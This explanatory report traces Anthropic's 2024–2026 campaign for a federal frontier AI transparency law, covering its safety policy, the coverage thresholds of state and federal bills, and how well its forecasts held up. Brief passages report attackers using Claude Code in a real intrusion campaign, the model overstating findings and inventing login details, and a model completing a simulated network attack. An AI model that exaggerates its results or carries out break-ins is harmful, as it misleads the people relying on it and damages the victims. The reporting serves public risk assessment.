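# Anthropic's proposals for a federal frontier AI transparency standard

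## Background: safety policies, system cards and federal law

Between October 2024 and December 2025 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, asked the federal government to make the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and the results of their safety tests. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a short proposal published on 7 July 2025, is the fullest version of the request (the 2025 transparency framework, from here on). Anthropic and several competitors were already publishing both kinds of document voluntarily, and any of them could stop. Anthropic based much of its case for a statute on this, arguing that a legal duty would keep developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. In December 2025, writing about a new California law, it added that competition might also lead a developer to drop its commitments "quietly".

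### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The models that qualify change quickly. Claude Opus 4 was one in May 2025, but a year later Anthropic was writing policy with Claude Mythos Preview in mind. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

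The fact that frontier models are general-purpose matters as much as their capability. The same model can draft a letter, write code or answer questions about microbiology, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. For this reason, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, the October 2024 post that began the campaign, argued that safety rules should apply to the underlying model. It added that training one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of specialised chips, which makes the model the easiest thing for a government to track. Anthropic conceded that rules for particular uses might make more sense where a business builds a model into its own product.

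The laws and proposals address catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, though each sets its own thresholds. The usual examples are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a major cyberattack, or acts outside its developer's control. Deepfakes, bias and fraud fall outside this debate, though other laws deal with them.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

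Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In it, the company committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The description here follows version 2.2 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), which was in force when the transparency framework appeared in 2025.

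The policy requires Anthropic to protect a model in specified ways if the model can do specified dangerous things. Anthropic fixes in advance the levels of ability that trigger this requirement and calls them Capability Thresholds. It calls the protections Required Safeguards and groups them into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the company borrowed the idea of safety levels from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covers systems with very basic abilities, such as a chess program, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. Until May 2025 Anthropic ran all its models under ASL-2.

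A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold, for example, when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it. Anthropic reasoned that such a model would greatly increase the number of people able to cause that sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. Reaching the threshold triggers two ASL-3 standards. The Deployment Standard requires protections against misuse that withstand persistent attempts to bypass them. The Security Standard requires strong protection against criminals and other non-state attackers stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

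Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in depth. A model meets this test if its effective compute, a measure of training computation that also accounts for more efficient methods, has risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in techniques for drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated. Anthropic then assesses the model more fully and has to show that it falls well short of the capability thresholds. If the company cannot show this, it must act as though the model had crossed a threshold, apply ASL-3 safeguards, and check whether the model needs ASL-4.

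Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic applied them as a precaution and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold. The new measures included automated filters that check users' inputs and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also counted more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weight files are so large that copying them would show up as unusual traffic.

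The Opus 4 case counts in the policy's favour, because the company accepted an extra burden without proof that it had to. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, and outsiders learned about lapses mainly when the company reported them. The October 2024 entry in the version log on its website (Anthropic, 2026) records that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that others skipped basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic itself also judged the risk from these shortfalls to be minimal, which may well be right.

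Test results have also become harder to interpret, which makes it less clear when an if-then rule applies. A model would reach another threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

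### From company policy to model law

In the 2025 text of the RSP, Anthropic hopes that other companies will adopt similar plans and that regulators may take ideas from it. In the October 2024 post, Anthropic went further and described such policies as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it". It argued there that the public and lawmakers had no way to check whether any developer was following its plan, and that society would want assurance that companies were keeping their promises. By July 2025 Anthropic was describing the secure development framework, the plan it wanted the law to require, as "akin to" its own RSP.

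These two arguments for a law call for different remedies. A duty to publish a plan addresses the worry that a developer will quietly withdraw it. Checking that the developer follows the plan requires something more, such as penalties for false statements or an outside examiner. A duty to publish also does not stop a developer from changing the plan. Anthropic replaced its own policy with what it called a "comprehensive rewrite" in February 2026, and a developer under a publication law could do the same if it published the new text.

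By 2025 several rivals had comparable plans, generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic's July proposal listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that had them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the other companies "all followed suit" within months of the RSP. Anthropic's own documents are somewhat more modest. The October 2024 post says that other laboratories adopted similar plans "to varying degrees", and the RSP acknowledges METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose responsible scaling framework it follows in spirit. Governments also pushed for such plans. Anthropic says that its policy helps it meet voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024.

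Critics accept that the plans have spread but focus on their weakness. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum the day Claude Opus 4 came out, points out that the United States had no binding rules for frontier systems and that all these plans remained voluntary.

The spread of the plans made a law easier to pass, because it could ask large developers for something they already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The overlap with industry practice is also some reason for caution about Anthropic's enthusiasm, because a company that proposes its own practice as the legal minimum can easily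 meet it.

### System cards

A safety framework is a plan that covers all of a developer's models, while a system card is a report on a particular release. The developer publishes the card with the model and summarises how it tested the model, what it found and what safeguards it added. "Model card" is an older name for much the same thing, and publishing one was already part of Anthropic's ASL-2 standard.

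Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is typical of the cards it publishes. It begins by describing the training data, which combined public internet text up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors and data-labelling firms, conversations from users who had agreed to this use, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Most of the card covers safety tests. It also describes how Anthropic decided to release the stronger model, Opus 4, under ASL-3 and keep Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

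A safety policy and a system card are more useful together. The policy sets out what a developer has promised to do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and the card provides test results to compare with that promise. Without the policy, readers would not know which results the developer had agreed in advance should change its decision. Even with both, they rely on the developer's account of its own tests.

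### Federal law, state law and preemption

A company that sells nationwide has to comply with both federal law and the laws of all fifty states. Where federal and state law conflict, the Constitution gives federal law priority. Federal law's displacement of state law is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when a company could not obey both laws at once, or when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law.

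How much a federal law displaces state law depends mostly on what Congress writes. The federal minimum wage lets states set a higher one, an arrangement called floor preemption. Other federal statutes bar states from regulating a subject at all. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that members of the House of Representatives put forward in June 2026, is closer to the second approach. As quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, it would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for up to three years. It would not affect state laws on what happens once a model is in use. The law firm DLA Piper thought, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that the bill could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

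If Congress does nothing, states may legislate, but courts can use a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause to strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial stake, relies on this doctrine in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. It argues that state AI bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders, and that small companies can neither separate their products by state nor pass the costs on. This argument is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers.

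Large developers have reason to want a single national law, which would give them one definition of who is covered, one set of documents to prepare and one regulator to answer to. In October 2024 Anthropic argued for a federal law on other grounds, saying that the federal government knows more than any state about bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and that a national law would strengthen its position in negotiations with other countries. Anthropic still backed California's SB 53 in September 2025 without waiting for Congress. It said that it preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations" but that AI would not wait for Washington, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

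Companies could also want a national rule out of self-interest, because a weak federal law with strong preemption would free them from stricter state laws. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported in October 2026 that Democrats in Congress have largely resisted preemption to protect safeguards enacted by states such as California, Illinois and New York. A company's support for "a federal standard" is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also specifies which state laws the standard would replace.

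### The documents

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had begun by calling for disclosure. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but could not say what form they would take. Detailed rules written that early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, he argued, while transparency would produce the evidence for better-targeted laws later. He gave this account while asking for stronger measures, but it is consistent with the July 2025 proposal, in which Anthropic said that disclosure could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted.

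| Date | Document | Form and occasion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *The case for targeted regulation* | Post on Anthropic's website, with an eighteen-month deadline for governments to act |
| 5 June 2025 | Op-ed by Dario Amodei | *New York Times* opinion piece against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| 7 July 2025 | *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (the 2025 transparency framework) | Policy proposal on Anthropic's website |
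| December 2025 | Restatement of the July proposal | Post on how Anthropic would comply with SB 53, shortly before that law took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| 10 June 2026 | Advanced AI Framework | Longer policy document, released with Amodei's essay |
| 16 October 2026 | Draft bill | Confidential legislative text; the date is that of Politico's report |

Only the October 2026 draft is written as a bill. Anthropic confirmed on the day of Politico's report that it was circulating the text among lawmakers, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Congress had still not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November midterm elections. On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals before Congress in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

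## The October 2024 warning and its eighteen-month deadline

Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on 31 October 2024, five days before the US presidential election. About a month earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Anthropic told governments to "urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months" and warned that the window for preventing the risks was closing fast.

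Anthropic based its case for a law on measured progress in AI. It argued that general abilities such as coding and scientific reasoning were improving quickly and would also help people who wanted to cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it did not know exactly when the real dangers would arrive, and treated this as a reason to prepare well ahead. It also warned that if governments delayed, they might end up with "knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress and still failed to prevent the harm.

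### The evidence

For coding, Anthropic cited SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must write a fix for a described fault in a real software project, and the fix is then tested. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems in October 2023. Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition, solved 13.5% in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% in October 2024.

These scores come from different versions of the test. Claude 2 was tested on the full set of problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Unlike Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also run code and try again. Part of the rise from 1.96% to 49% therefore reflects cleaner problems and better tools, but the improvement over one year is still large even after allowing generously for these differences.

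For science, Anthropic used GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. The best model score on its hardest section was 38.8% when the benchmark came out in November 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% that September. Human experts scored 81.2%, so the gap between them and the best model shrank from about 42 points to about 4 in ten months.

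Neither benchmark measures the ability to cause harm, but Anthropic also cited two findings that bear on it. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, had found that current models could already assist with a broad range of offensive hacking tasks, though Anthropic gave no figures to support this. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, had concluded that people could use models to obtain expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and that several models answered science questions about as well as people with PhDs.

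Anthropic then acknowledged that the "uplift" from a frontier model, meaning the extra help it gives someone who already has the internet and ordinary software, was "still relatively small", a point that much of the press coverage left out. The company added that this uplift was growing rapidly and that the potential for misuse would probably follow the same trend as the models' general abilities.

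The argument depends most on this last step, which has the least support. A model that answers graduate-level chemistry questions well may still be little help to someone who cannot keep a cell culture alive. To infer a weapons risk from test scores, Anthropic needed evidence that a lack of knowledge was holding attackers back, and in 2024 it had little.

The company also recalled warning about a year earlier that frontier models might pose real risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. It now believed that those risks were "substantially closer". Counted from autumn 2023, the two to three years run from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026, and the eighteen-month deadline fell in the middle of that period.

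### Three requirements for a law

Anthropic recommended its own Responsible Scaling Policy as a starting point because, it said, the policy's commitments had forced the company to hire for security and safety testing before any problem arose and had made staff turn abstract worries about misuse into specific scenarios. It is unclear whether a legal duty would have the same effect on a less willing company, though Anthropic's three requirements for a law show that it had thought about this problem.

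Transparency came first on its list. Developers would have to publish a plan like the RSP, describing in general terms which model abilities would trigger which safeguards, and risk evaluations for each new generation of models. The law would also need some way to check that these statements were accurate.

Anthropic conceded that transparency would not be enough, since a company "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It therefore also wanted the law to give developers a reason to write effective plans, and suggested several ways to do so. A regulator could name the dangers that every plan had to address, under some standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to companies. It could instead set standards that the plans had to meet, or compare the plans and hold a company to account if its plan fell obviously below the best practice of the others. Anthropic said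 it was uncertain which mechanism would work best and insisted only that the mechanism be flexible.

Anthropic's remaining requirement was a simple law that companies could easily understand and that imposed no burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk. It feared that if people came to associate preventing catastrophes with illogical rules, they would turn against both.

The demands for flexibility and simplicity conflict. A simple law with fixed duties soon goes out of date, but a flexible one must give someone discretion over what counts as good enough. Companies tend to fear that discretion, and lawmakers have to decide who should hold it. Anthropic said it was not wedded to any one approach and wanted something that "a critical mass of stakeholders" could support, which was reasonable for an initial proposal but left the hardest choice to others.

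Anthropic ultimately campaigned mainly for transparency. Amodei defended that choice in June 2026 by saying that, in Anthropic's experience with the RSP, a fixed list of requirements could easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly mattered, while the list left out some of the largest risks. He noted that a company can rewrite its own policy when this happens, but amending a statute is much harder. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but it is weaker against the looser mechanisms in the October 2024 post, such as comparing plans, because Anthropic had designed them to avoid that problem.

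### Rules for models, whether open or closed

The post ended with answers to sceptics, the most important of which concerned its preference for regulating models over particular uses of them. Anthropic allowed an exception for businesses that build a model into their own products, but noted that many of those products, perhaps most, let the customer interact with the model in some way, so the customer could in principle still use it for anything.

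Within days, the leaders of Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz took the opposite position in a joint statement, asking lawmakers to focus on how people apply and misuse AI. Their approach spares developers from answering for strangers' crimes and puts no burden on harmless uses, which are the great majority. But for catastrophic risks, a rule about use adds little. Building a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and someone willing to commit it will not be deterred by a further offence of using AI to do so. To prevent such an attack, the law has to act earlier, when the developer is one of the few parties able to do anything.

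The same question is harder to answer for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic argued that a law should neither favour nor disfavour these models, and should treat any model according to the risk found in uniform tests. It also argued that the law should push developers to address any special risks that openness created, such as the ease with which users can retrain a model on new data.

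The rule treats everyone equally on paper, but it would probably burden open models more, because a company that has published its weights can no longer filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model, as a company with private weights can. The same week, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a tool for military intelligence on Meta's openly released Llama 2. Meta replied that its terms forbade such use. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that Meta could not enforce those terms once the weights were public, but added that the tools did not seem to be particularly good. Supporters of Anthropic's rule can answer that the extra burden reflects a real difference in risk. Opponents can reply that uniform tests measure what a model might do wrong but not what people gain from being able to study and adapt it.

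Anthropic wanted regulation to greatly reduce risk at a small and manageable cost, and suggested that tests should quickly clear models that posed no catastrophic risk. It also argued that some safety work benefits the companies that do it, saying that its own safety research had helped its wider research several times and that the security measures in a responsible scaling policy (RSP) also protect a company's trade secrets from theft.

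### SB 1047 and the first reactions

Many readers judged the post by what Anthropic had done about SB 1047 that summer. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes. According to a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, after the bill was vetoed, supporters told critics that this standard echoed existing law and that amendments had largely addressed concerns about open-source models. They also quoted Anthropic's warnings about misuse as evidence that the threat was real.

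Anthropic's support for the bill was more hesitant. It first told the legislature it would back the bill if lawmakers amended it. Lawmakers adopted many of its suggestions but left out many others. On 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this". Two months later, it said it had been positive about the bill overall, but called it imperfect and blamed its failure on a lack of broad support.

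The post pleased some of the people who had wanted more. Transformer called the advice "pretty sensible". Close followers of the subject who had supported SB 1047 welcomed the change of tone but asked why it had not come in August. They thought a law that required developers to write safety plans, gave them a reason to write good ones and left the details flexible sounded much like the bill Newsom had just vetoed. They found the appeal to broad support weak, since both houses of the legislature had passed the bill. They also noted that Anthropic did not say what the bill should have done differently, except that a federal law would be better.

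Anthropic's harshest critics accused it of lobbying to water the bill down. Its defenders answered that it had tried to turn a strong bill with no chance of passing into a weaker one that might pass. Newsom vetoed the weaker version, which makes the defenders' claim hard to judge. His stated objection does not help Anthropic's case much. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that he had criticised the bill for its limited focus on the largest models, and Anthropic kept that focus in its next proposal.

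In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, Wiener's follow-up to SB 1047, without its earlier reservations about costs and benefits. It said it had carefully considered the lessons of SB 1047, and it cited the October 2024 post as proof that it had long wanted regulation.

### What the eighteen months could mean

News reports presented the deadline as firmer than Anthropic had. The blog Centennial Man (2024) reposted a ZDNET article under the headline "Anthropic warns of AI catastrophe if governments don't regulate in 18 months". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes for Regulations as Britain Launches AI Testing Platform* said governments had just eighteen months to put effective rules in place before the risks escalated. Anthropic had set a period for governments to act but had not forecast a catastrophe at the end of it.

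The post's main sentence is hard to test because "take action on AI policy" could mean anything from holding a hearing to passing a statute, and there is no way to measure whether a window has closed. The post also contains claims that evidence could support or undermine, and these deserve separate treatment.

| Claim in the October 2024 post | What would support it | What would count against it |
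|---|---|---|
| The window for preventing risks in advance is closing fast | A serious harm that a law passed by April 2026 would probably have prevented | A law passed later that still arrives before any serious harm |
| Models might pose real risks in hacking and in weapons by about autumn 2026 | Attackers doing serious damage that they could not have done without a frontier model | Trials in which the newest models give attackers little help |
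| The next models will be better at hacking because they can plan over many steps | Independent tests in which newer models complete longer attacks | Flat results from one generation to the next |
| Uplift is small but growing rapidly | Repeated trials in which the benefit rises with each generation | No measurable benefit from much stronger models |

The claim about the window is close to untestable, because both tests of it depend on guessing what a law would have done. This matters for the charge that critics made most often, which was regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, published an essay on the dangers of AI in October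 2025. A deadline that no event could refute would be useful to a company doing that, but also to a sincere company that did not know when the danger would come. The post's wording is not enough to tell which of these Anthropic was, although a company trying to scare people had no need to volunteer that the uplift was still small.

### The law at the end of April 2026

The federal government was doing less to regulate AI at the end of the eighteen months than at the start. In October 2024 an executive order by President Biden still required some developers to report to the government on their training methods and security measures, including the results of vulnerability tests. Donald Trump won the election six days after Anthropic's post, and the Benton Institute's *Trump plans to dismantle Biden AI safeguards after victory* (2024) described his plan to scrap the order on taking office. He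 revoked it on his first day, in January 2025, and Congress passed nothing to replace it. In December 2025 Trump signed another order that, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, used federal funding and enforcement to try to halt states' efforts to regulate AI.

The states had made more progress. Anthropic had also called it critical for lawmakers, companies and campaigners to develop a workable framework within the next year, and California narrowly met that timeline when its legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect four months before the eighteen-month deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first law in the country to make large developers publish details of how they prevent risks to public safety.

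New York also acted, but its law was not in effect by April. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the state's RAISE Act with wording taken directly from SB 53, as Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported, and the final version does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois passed its bill, SB 315, after the deadline. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* linked that vote to the efforts of opponents of regulation, who had spent a year stalling a federal framework.

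On 30 April 2026, one American state had a frontier AI law in force, and it met much of Anthropic's request for transparency. Anthropic had also asked for a mechanism to push companies towards effective plans, but that proposal had made little progress anywhere in the country, and Anthropic had stopped pressing for it.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argued that binding rules were unlikely to pass in under a year, as Amodei's plan to begin with transparency and add stronger rules later seemed to require. SB 53, a fairly light disclosure law, had passed almost three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The newsletter called the plan a negligently risky bet for someone who believed his own warnings. Anthropic could answer that a stronger bill had already failed in 2024, and that a light law in force does more than a strict one that a governor vetoes. That would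 explain why the company lowered its demands, but it would not speed up the binding rules, which were Transformer's concern.

### The models at the end of April 2026

Anthropic's forecast about hacking has held up best. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. This account comes from the company whose product the attackers used. However, Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings and invented login details that did not work, which slowed the attackers down.

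In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) published independent test results for Claude Mythos Preview that pointed the same way. It was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network from beginning to end, and it succeeded in three of its ten attempts. Anthropic had predicted in 2024 that the next models would be more dangerous in this way, because they would be able to plan over long tasks. However, the simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, so the result is limited evidence of how the model would fare against a well-protected company.

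The evidence on biology is much more mixed. Anthropic activated protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution because it could no longer rule the danger out, so the protections don't confirm that the danger was there.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested this more directly. Researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone while attempting practical tasks of the sort needed to produce a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and so few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI.

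This trial is the best available check on the link between test scores and misuse, and its result goes against Anthropic's prediction of rapid growth. Models in mid-2025 scored far better on science questions than those of October 2024, but novices doing lab work gained no clear advantage from them. However, the trial did not include trained biologists, who might get more out of a model's advice, and it did not test Mythos Preview or any other 2026 model. Repeating it with newer models would show whether the uplift was growing, but no such result had appeared by the deadline.

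Amodei's account in June 2026 fits this division. A few months before the end of the two to three years that Anthropic had allowed, he treated the risk from hacking as established and wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

He also described the politics very differently from how Anthropic had in October 2024. He thought governments' first steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology, but that policymakers were now unusually open to bold action, and he called the moment "a unique window of opportunity". About six weeks after the eighteen months ended, Anthropic saw a better chance of passing a law than it had at the start. The two descriptions are compatible only if the 2024 window was a chance to act before the dangers arrived. That chance had largely gone for hacking by April 2026, and it had produced only one state disclosure law. The February trial suggests that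 some of the chance remained for biology.

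## Which developers the rules would cover

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed that disclosure rules cover the largest developers of frontier models, but it only outlined how to define them. Lawmakers would identify these developers by combining five measures: the computing power used to train a model, the cost of that computing, the model's performance in evaluations, the developer's annual revenue, and its spending on research and development.

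Anthropic wrote that it had discussed cutoffs on the order of $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending. It presented these figures as examples, invited start-ups to comment on the right levels, and called for periodic reviews. It gave no figures for computing power, computing cost or performance. The legal outline behind the announcement, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would exempt "start-ups and very small companies" based on annual revenue or total R&D spending, but it contains no figures.

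The "or" in both documents is ambiguous. Anthropic may have meant that the rules would cover a company over either threshold, or that lawmakers should choose one of the two. Under the second reading, a laboratory that spends billions and sells almost nothing would not be covered if lawmakers chose revenue. Anthropic's 2026 text covers companies over either threshold.

### What each measure catches and misses

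Engineers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic calculations. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a regulator can check it without judging how dangerous the model is. California's SB 53 counts planned computation, so a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use enough computation to meet the law's threshold. Some duties can therefore apply before the model is finished.

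A FLOP count doesn't reflect gains in efficiency. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a rival could match a model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP using 10²⁶ a year later, and less than 10²⁵ shortly after the third year. At that rate, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would delay the point at which such a model falls below it by about two years. Effective compute, the measure in Anthropic's RSP, accounts for better methods. It suits a company judging its own models, but a regulator would find it harder to verify than a raw count.

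Computing cost measures a training run in dollars. It identifies well-funded developers, but it falls whenever chips get cheaper, even if the model is just as capable.

Evaluation performance is the most direct measure of what a model can do, which is what the law is meant to address. A threshold based on it would cover dangerous models and exempt harmless ones, regardless of how much money their developers have. But developers would have to run the tests to find out whether the law applied to them, and someone would have to keep the tests current. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that evaluation methods go out of date within months. None of the laws and bills compared below uses performance to decide who is covered.

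Revenue is easy to audit and gives some idea of what a company can afford, but a revenue threshold misses a rich laboratory with no product, including one that keeps its best model for its own research. It can also be slow to cover a fast-growing company. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

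A threshold based on R&D spending would cover a laboratory with no product, but it would miss a developer that made a cheap copy of a strong model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's output. A threshold based on capital spending can be too broad. Anthropic's 2025 example would also cover a company that spent $1 billion on data centres and trained nothing, unless the computing or performance thresholds, which the example does not specify, excluded it.

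### The thresholds in 2026

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the examples with a fixed test. A developer is covered if it trains models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D.

The revenue threshold is five times the 2025 example and counts only revenue from AI. The computing threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP used in SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed that bill, it called 10²⁶ FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. The lower threshold is consistent with that concern.

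SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, an online legal library. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so a frontier developer can be large even if it earns almost nothing from AI. Most of the law's duties fall on large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report on each model, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions.

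New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing in total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the dollar tests on computing and adopted California's definitions. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) confirms the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

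Illinois uses the same two numbers in SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and like New York's law it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but sorts developers into three tiers. On the first day of each month, officials would total the revenue and the AI spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). To count as large or very large, a developer must meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Spending covers training,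 fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

| Law or proposal | Computing | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 (examples only) | No figure | About $100 million annual revenue, or about $1 billion annual R&D or capital spending |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion annual AI R&D |
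| SB 53 (California), RAISE as amended (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 10²⁶ | For the large tier, more than $500 million gross revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $50 million gross revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion gross revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending |

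The thresholds in the October 2026 draft bill are unclear. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in the June framework. This suggests that the bill uses the framework's test for which developers to cover, but the article doesn't include any thresholds.

All of these tests cover few companies today. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta under the June 2026 test. For SB 53, Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates five to eight companies, including Microsoft, but also claims that no current model reaches 10²⁶ operations. Both statements could be true only if those companies had begun training such models but not finished, because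 the law covers only companies that have trained or started training a model above that threshold, whatever their revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* is more plausible. It says a handful of models already exceed the threshold and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Four invented companies

The four invented companies below show how the tests differ. Their financial figures are annual and have stayed the same for three years.

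- A research laboratory earns $50 million, all from AI, and spends $1.2 billion on AI R&D. Its largest model took 3×10²⁶ FLOP.
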